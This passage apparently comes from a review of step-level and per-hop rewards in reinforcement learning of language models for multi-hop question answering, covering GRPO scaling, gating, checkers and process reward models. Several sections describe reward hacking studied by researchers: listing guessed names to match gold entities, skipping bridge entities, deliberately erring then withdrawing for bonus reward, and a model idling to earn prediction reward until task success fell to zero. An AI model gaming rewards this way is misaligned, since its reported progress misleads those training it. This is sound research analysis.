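The evidence reward helped with random documents but had mixed results with the other two kinds of distraction. The average gain over the nine comparisons was 0.4 points. Two of the three models did worse with the reward on misleading text, which a language model had written to resemble useful evidence for each question. Misleading text also lowered scores the most in tests of untrained models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 87.3% on MuSiQue without distractions, 85.0% with random documents and 37.4% with misleading text.

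Lee and colleagues report larger gains over all eleven datasets, which also cover mathematics, social bias and tool use. They report the largest gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, a rise in harmonic mean from 38.1 to 55.5. But the eleven scores in their table have a harmonic mean of 44.6, so the gain is closer to 7 points than 17.

*LongR* (2026) reports no such benefit. It rewards a model for consulting a long document. When looking for one hidden fact, that model cited irrelevant passages almost exactly as often as a model trained with the outcome reward alone, at every document length.

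### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to have compared per-hop and outcome rewards on easy and hard wordings of the same chains. The GRAIN ablation comes closest on wording, but it scores a whole graph instead of each hop.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, used the most relevant question design. They wrote synthetic stories in which people sell, lend and break objects, and separately varied the number of events affecting the object in question, from one to ten, and the amount of distracting activity around it, on six levels. They trained a small model with 107 million parameters on different parts of this grid, using the same number of questions each time. Training on a mixture of long chains with few distractions and short chains with many gave an overall score 7.2 points higher than varying only length, and 5.5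 points higher than varying only distractions. Practice on long chains therefore did not fully replace practice with distractions.

Zhu and colleagues also varied how much of the reward depended on the written reasoning. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model became worse at working out which event was missing from a story. Basing 20% of the reward on the reasoning prevented this. But they report these results by question type, not by level of distraction. Their reward also requires the whole reasoning trace to match the reference, so it gives no credit for single hops. A test response counts as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning match the reference, so rewarding the reasoning trains the model directly for the test.

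To fill the gap, researchers could take chains of two to six hops from a knowledge graph and discard any that fail Trivedi and colleagues' connectedness test. They would supply the facts in a passage so they could rename entities freely, and write each question once plainly and once with each change in wording. Each question with descriptions would need a plainly worded question with the same number of hops for comparison.

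They would then train copies of one model on the same plainly worded questions with the same number of rollouts. Some copies would get only the outcome reward, and others would also get a reward for each hop, applied to the tokens of that hop. A second round with mixed wordings would show whether varied training data makes the step reward unnecessary, as it might for renaming. With invented numbers, the results for one chain length might look like this:

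| Reward | Plain wording (%) | Hard wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 65 | 45 |
| Outcome and per-hop | 73 | 60 |
| Gain (points) | 8 | 15 |

The relevant number is the difference between the two gains, which is 7 points here. With 1,000 questions in each cell and accuracy near 50%, its standard error is about 3 points if the cells are independent. Using the same chains in every cell should reduce that error. Each reward would also need several training runs, since changing only the seed moved some of Jiang and Zhai's results by more than 2 points.

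Even if a step reward raised the success rate per hop by the same amount in both wordings, final accuracy could still make it appear to help less on the harder one. On a four-hop question, raising the rate per hop from 90% to 95% adds 16 percentage points to final accuracy, but raising it from 80% to 85% adds only 11. The researchers should therefore also test each hop separately in both wordings, giving the model the correct entity from the previous hop each time.

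## What goes wrong when intermediate steps are rewarded?

A step reward reinforces whatever its check detects. Some checks search the text for a name, while others use a language model to judge the step. A model in training can learn to satisfy either kind without reasoning any better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model gives high scores to steps that only look plausible, "the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

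### Naming entities without using them

Exact matching does not distinguish a name the model worked out from one it guessed or listed among other candidates. On the *Revenant* question, a model could write that the actor might be DiCaprio, Damon or Crowe, and the film *Titanic*, *Good Will Hunting* or *L.A. Confidential*. Under E-GRPO, that sentence would match both gold entities.

Longer responses have room for more names, so trainers limit length. Zhao and colleagues not only give overlong rollouts a reward of 0 but also leave them out of the update, because training on them could make early runs collapse. Stephen and Jha subtract up to one point from long responses. Their path reward for neuroscience questions has further safeguards:

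path reward = min((0.8 × coverage + 0.3 if the reasoning names at least two path entities) × repetition factor, 0.8)

The repetition factor lowers the reward for repetitive text, and the cap keeps the path reward well below the two-point difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

However, under this formula the model can earn the full path reward without mentioning the bridge entity. Stephen and Jha apply the formula to two-hop questions, whose paths have three entities. Naming any two gives 0.53 + 0.3 = 0.83, which is above the cap. If the question names the first entity and the last one is the answer, the model can name those two and skip the bridge entity between them.

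One of Stephen and Jha's own examples suggests that the reasoning can fit the path only loosely. The question describes mice that lose fine motor control when researchers silence certain neurons. The path leads from local interneurons through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, and Stephen and Jha say the model's reasoning follows it. But the reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum, and mostly repeats phrases from the question and the answer options.

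The citation and connection checks used by Zhang and colleagues are harder to satisfy with a list of guesses.

Even correct, well-supported steps may have no influence on the answer. Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *H-GRPO*, using a three-billion-parameter model that answers questions about where things are in a picture. At each step, the model writes a sub-question, answers it, and draws a box around the evidence. When the researchers masked the boxed areas and asked again, accuracy fell by 11 to 20 points on three benchmarks, so the model needed information in the boxes. But hiding the objects that a question asks about would hurt almost any model. The researchers also ran this test only on a model trained with step rewards, so it doesn't show whether those rewards made the model rely more on its own steps.

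### How a small bonus becomes a full-sized update

When every rollout in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of a step bonus, as it does for E-GRPO's α. If only one rollout in a failed group of three earns a bonus, its advantage is +1.41 however small the bonus is, the same advantage a single success would get if the other two failed.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, traced a complete collapse in training to this effect, in a study with 74 preregistered training conditions. The main experiments used a four-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the model predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program checked the prediction and paid

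step reward = 0.1 × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

The reward for completing the task was 10. The step rewards telescope, so over a rollout they add up to at most 0.1 in either direction, or 1% of the reward for success. They resemble potential-based shaping, but its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

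In groups where every rollout failed, the only differences in reward came from these small amounts and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions. GRPO scaled these differences up to full size, and did so more strongly than in the example with three rollouts because the software compared single steps instead of whole rollouts. The largest possible advantage among n values is √(n − 1), which is about 1.7 for four rollouts but about 14 for the 200 steps in those rollouts. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, both positive and negative. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed the size of the advantages and didn't prevent the collapse.

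A model can predict its next observation most easily by going where nothing changes. As the model did this more often, it completed fewer tasks. More groups of attempts then had no success, which strengthened the pressure to be predictable. The success rate reached 34% at training step 25, began to decline around step 45 and was zero by step 85. By then the model's predictions were perfect and every attempt ran until the 50-step limit.

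The table shows what happened when Wang removed one part of the cause at a time. Each version was trained once, and its success rate is the average of the last six checks during training.

| Prediction reward | How GRPO calculated advantages | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | As usual | 49.5 |
| Yes | As usual | 1.0 |
| Yes | As usual, but skipping groups where every rollout failed | 39.6 |
| Yes | Without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
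| No | Without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 |

Leaving out the division was enough to prevent the collapse, but the model did just as well without the prediction reward. Skipping the failed groups worked less well, and for per-hop rewards it would also discard the groups where those rewards are most needed.

The damage was permanent in these runs. When Wang switched off the division 70 steps after a model had collapsed, its success rate stayed at zero. Phasing out the prediction reward before performance began to decline left the model with a 40.1% success rate.

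Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. The success rate fell to 23.4%, but the model didn't collapse, presumably because it couldn't learn to increase a random reward. The scaling does the most harm when the model can earn the bonus without doing the task.

A reward for correct hops should be safer than a reward for predictions, because finding DiCaprio usually helps to answer the question, whereas standing still never finishes a household task. Zhao and colleagues trained successfully with E-GRPO, which compares whole rollouts and so limits the advantage in a group of eight to about 2.6. But in a group where every answer is wrong, a rollout that lists likely names could still get a full-sized positive advantage.

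Without the division, rewards of 0, 0 and 0.3 give advantages of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, while a success among two complete failures gets +0.67, so the trainer's choice of α matters again. Removing the division doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. In a separate test on 140 ALFWorld games, Wang's model trained without the division or the prediction reward scored 57.9%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary GRPO. *AlphaBet* (2026) found in a controlled test that leaving out the division improved the probability estimates of models that forecast events and made no significant difference to their accuracy. Even without the division, partial credit would still give wrong steps in the best failed rollout a smaller positive advantage.

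### Paying for steps only when the answer is right

Gating is a stricter remedy, because a rollout with a wrong answer earns nothing for its steps. Stephen and Jha use it so that a model can't collect reward for mentioning the right concepts on the way to a wrong conclusion. The gate also changes which rollouts a trainer can tell apart:

| Two rollouts in one group | Outcome reward | E-GRPO | Gated path reward |
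|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer through the chain and right answer from memory | Tie | Tie | The chain earns more |
| Near-miss and complete failure | Tie | The near-miss earns more | Tie |

Gated rewards add information only about attempts that reach the correct answer, whereas E-GRPO adds information about attempts that don't. A gated reward can therefore discourage lucky guesses but can't help a model that never reaches the answer.

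The less often the model succeeds, the more step rewards the gate withholds. Stephen and Jha estimate that their model would have earned no path reward on 15 to 20% of its attempts at two-hop questions before any training, and they use supervised training first to reduce that share. On ten-hop questions, a model that gets each hop right with probability 0.6 fails 99.4% of its attempts, so a gate would withhold almost all the step rewards where the outcome reward is also weakest.

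Peh and colleagues multiply the two rewards instead of adding them:

reward = small format reward + answer reward × max(0, step score − threshold)

The answer reward is 1 or 0. A response earns more than the format reward only if its answer is right and its steps score at or above the threshold. This strongly discourages guessing, provided the step score is accurate.

Neither team reports results without the gate. The most direct evidence for gating is still the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a search model did worse on all four benchmarks when wrong answers could also earn step rewards. But their method adds the step reward to the score for the whole rollout, so wrong steps are rewarded along with right ones. A gate may matter less when each step is credited separately, because finding DiCaprio can then be rewarded without rewarding the wrong film.

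### When the checker is wrong

*StepGap* describes an ungated reward with local credit, in which a checker compares each step of a search with the evidence found so far. Within the checker, language models do the reading, and a smaller model then judges whether a quoted passage supports the claim. The checker gives each step one of four labels, and the next step can receive a higher reward by making the repair that fits the label.

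| Label | Reward for the step | Repair | Reward for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | +0.20 | None | None |
| Missing bridge (relevant evidence that doesn't establish the claim) | −0.05 | Search for the missing link | +0.10 |
| Irrelevant evidence | −0.10 | Search again | +0.10 |
| Contradicted claim | +0.05 | Withdraw the claim | +0.15 |

Ignoring a gap costs 0.15, and repeating nearly the same query costs 0.05. A right final answer earns 1.

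In a short comparison, penalising contradicted claims made them rarer, but only because the model wrote vaguer claims that were harder to check. When contradicted claims earned a small bonus instead, they became more common at first and then declined.

But the bonus creates another loophole. A contradicted claim followed by a sound step that withdraws it earns 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.40, the same as two sound steps in a row. The model can therefore make an error on purpose and correct it without lowering its reward. The program also recognises a withdrawal partly by phrases such as "actually" and "wait", which a model could learn to insert. The researchers saw no sign of this in runs of 200 training iterations but warn that longer training could produce it.

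They tested the checker on 181 human-labelled steps from 82 questions. It caught 73% of the faulty steps, and 71% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Since 59% of the steps were faulty overall, a flag is only modest evidence of an error.

A common way of scoring such checkers would have hidden this weakness, because it counts a success whenever the checker flags any step in a rollout with a wrong answer. The model answered 69 of the 82 questions wrongly, so a checker that flagged every step would catch all 69 and raise 13 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, would be 2 × 69 / (2 × 69 + 13), or 91.4%. A version that used GPT-5-mini at every stage got the same score, yet it did no better than chance at separating faulty steps from sound ones. The StepGap checker scored only 81.2% but was better at judging single steps.

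The researchers trained two models with these labels, and the next table shows the results. Each figure is average exact-match accuracy over three runs on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Reward added to the outcome reward | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Gap or no gap | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Four labels | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| Four labels and repairs | 35.4 | 25.4 |

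The full reward raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points. The paper's headline figure of 5.6 points comes from a single run with an unusually weak baseline of 29.8%. With Llama, the same reward lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and the simpler two-label version made both models worse. The researchers suspect that reward sizes tuned for Qwen don't suit Llama. Anyone switching to a different model would have to test the reward again.

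### Later steps that hide an earlier error

If the trainer averages a checker's step scores, it can rank rollouts wrongly even when the checker judges every step correctly. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two rollouts on the *Revenant* question.

| Path | Step scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with Matt Damon, then two correct lookups | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
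| Correct throughout, but the checker is less sure | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The Damon path has the higher average because its later steps make up for the first one. *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this risk compensation. This problem matters most in fields such as medicine, where a path can reach the right disease through an irrelevant symptom.

Their remedy is to multiply instead. SCPRM estimates the risk that each step is wrong, given the path so far, and adds up logarithms:

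score so far = log(1 − risk of step 1) + log(1 − risk of step 2) + …

No term can be positive, so later steps can't make up for an early error. But every extra step lowers the score a little, which penalises long paths even when they are right. With a risk of 5% per step, the product is 0.86 after three steps and 0.60 after ten. SCPRM therefore adds a second term for how well the path matches the kinds of entity the question asks for, such as a disease, then a gene, then a microRNA.

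Chen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to measure how often each scorer ranked a good path above a flawed one. SCPRM did so 95.3% of the time on medical questions, 88.1% on legal questions and 81.9% on ComplexWebQuestions, compared with 91.8%, 86.7% and 80.2% for an ordinary process reward model. Removing the cumulative term lowered SCPRM's figures by about 10 to 12 points, but that version is worse than the ordinary model, so SCPRM's lead of 1.4 to 3.5 points over the ordinary model is a better estimate of what the remedy adds. Chen and colleagues use SCPRM to guide a search through the graph, so the results don't show whether it would work as a training reward.

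A permanent penalty for an error suits a path through a graph better than written reasoning, where a model that wrongly names Matt Damon may later notice the mistake and return to DiCaprio. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) therefore keep judging steps after an error and give credit for a new search that tries something different. Their labelling model, QwQ-32B, considers both the logic of a step and the retrieved evidence, but gives the step a single label, good or bad.

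An eight-billion-parameter judge learns to reproduce these labels and give a reason for each. Kim and colleagues then explore several next steps from the same point and rank them by how well their continuations do, plus 0.3 if the judge approves the step. They train the model on pairs of better and worse steps with Direct Preference Optimization. Because both steps in a pair start from the same text, a step can count as good even if an earlier one was wrong.

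For comparison, they trained another model on pairs from the same explored steps, ranked only by how good the final answers were. Among the correct answers each model gave to 1,500 questions, 26.8% contained a flawed intermediate step with the judge, compared with 40.3% without it. The number of correct answers also rose, from 447 to 474. However, they used QwQ-32B both to count the answers with flawed steps and to supply the training labels, so part of the improvement may come from learning that model's preferences.

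QwQ-32B's labels mostly matched those of other judges. They matched the researchers' labels 84% of the time on a sample of 50 rollouts. They matched Claude Opus 4.7's labels on 81% of about 500 steps, including 91% of final answers and 77% of searches, but only 56% of the steps that contained reasoning without a search. The labels are therefore least reliable for steps where the judge has only the logic to evaluate.

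The judge raised average accuracy from 32.7% to 34.5%, but not because the model got better at long chains. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points on the single-hop benchmark, by an average of 1.8 on the four multi-hop ones, and by only 0.2 on MuSiQue. Increasing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced average accuracy to 31.4%, lower than without the judge, but a bonus of 1.0 gave 33.4%. This irregular pattern suggests that chance plays a part.

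Results were much worse when Kim and colleagues also used the judge's written reasons. They showed the judge's criticism to a model and added the corrected attempts to the training data, and average accuracy fell to 23.8%. They attribute this to the style of the corrected attempts, which often discussed the criticism, although the model never receives criticism in normal use.

### Valid routes that the gold chain leaves out

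A gold chain records one route to the answer, but there may be others. For the *Revenant* question, a solver could check which stars of 1997 films later won the Oscar, and so reach *Titanic* before DiCaprio. Another route can also pass through different entities, as when two drugs are linked both by a gene and by a disease.

A gated path reward can penalize a valid alternative route as heavily as a wrong answer. Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly, but three receive Stephen and Jha's maximum reward of 1.8 and the fourth receives less because it takes another route. GRPO gives the three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, however small the difference in reward. If the fourth answer were wrong, its advantage would also be −1.73. Under E-GRPO, all four correct rollouts would receive a reward of 1, so the group would produce no update.

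Peh and colleagues allow the model's steps to come in a different order from the reference steps. They pair the two sets of steps in whichever way gives the best total match, then divide that total by the number of steps in the longer list. The table compares this method with matching steps in a fixed order and with rewarding only the answer and its format.

| Benchmark | No step reward (%) | Fixed order (%) | Any order (%) |
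|---|---|---|---|
| RoboSpatial | 69.4 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| CV-Bench | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 49.0 | 50.9 | 51.5 |

Allowing steps in any order changed accuracy by less than a point. It could even be a drawback for dependency chains, because a model that guesses James Cameron first and fills in DiCaprio and *Titanic* afterwards would get the same score as one that resolved the hops in order. It also doesn't help a model that reaches the right answer through different entities. Those steps match the reference poorly, so the response could fall below the threshold and receive only the format reward.

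The other designs leave more room for such routes. Chen and colleagues treat any path with a right answer and no faulty step as a good example, so a question can have several good paths. The checkers in *StepGap* and PRO-Step compare each step with the retrieved passages instead of a gold chain. The model then depends on the checker to recognise sound steps, and the StepGap checker wrongly flagged about four in ten of them.
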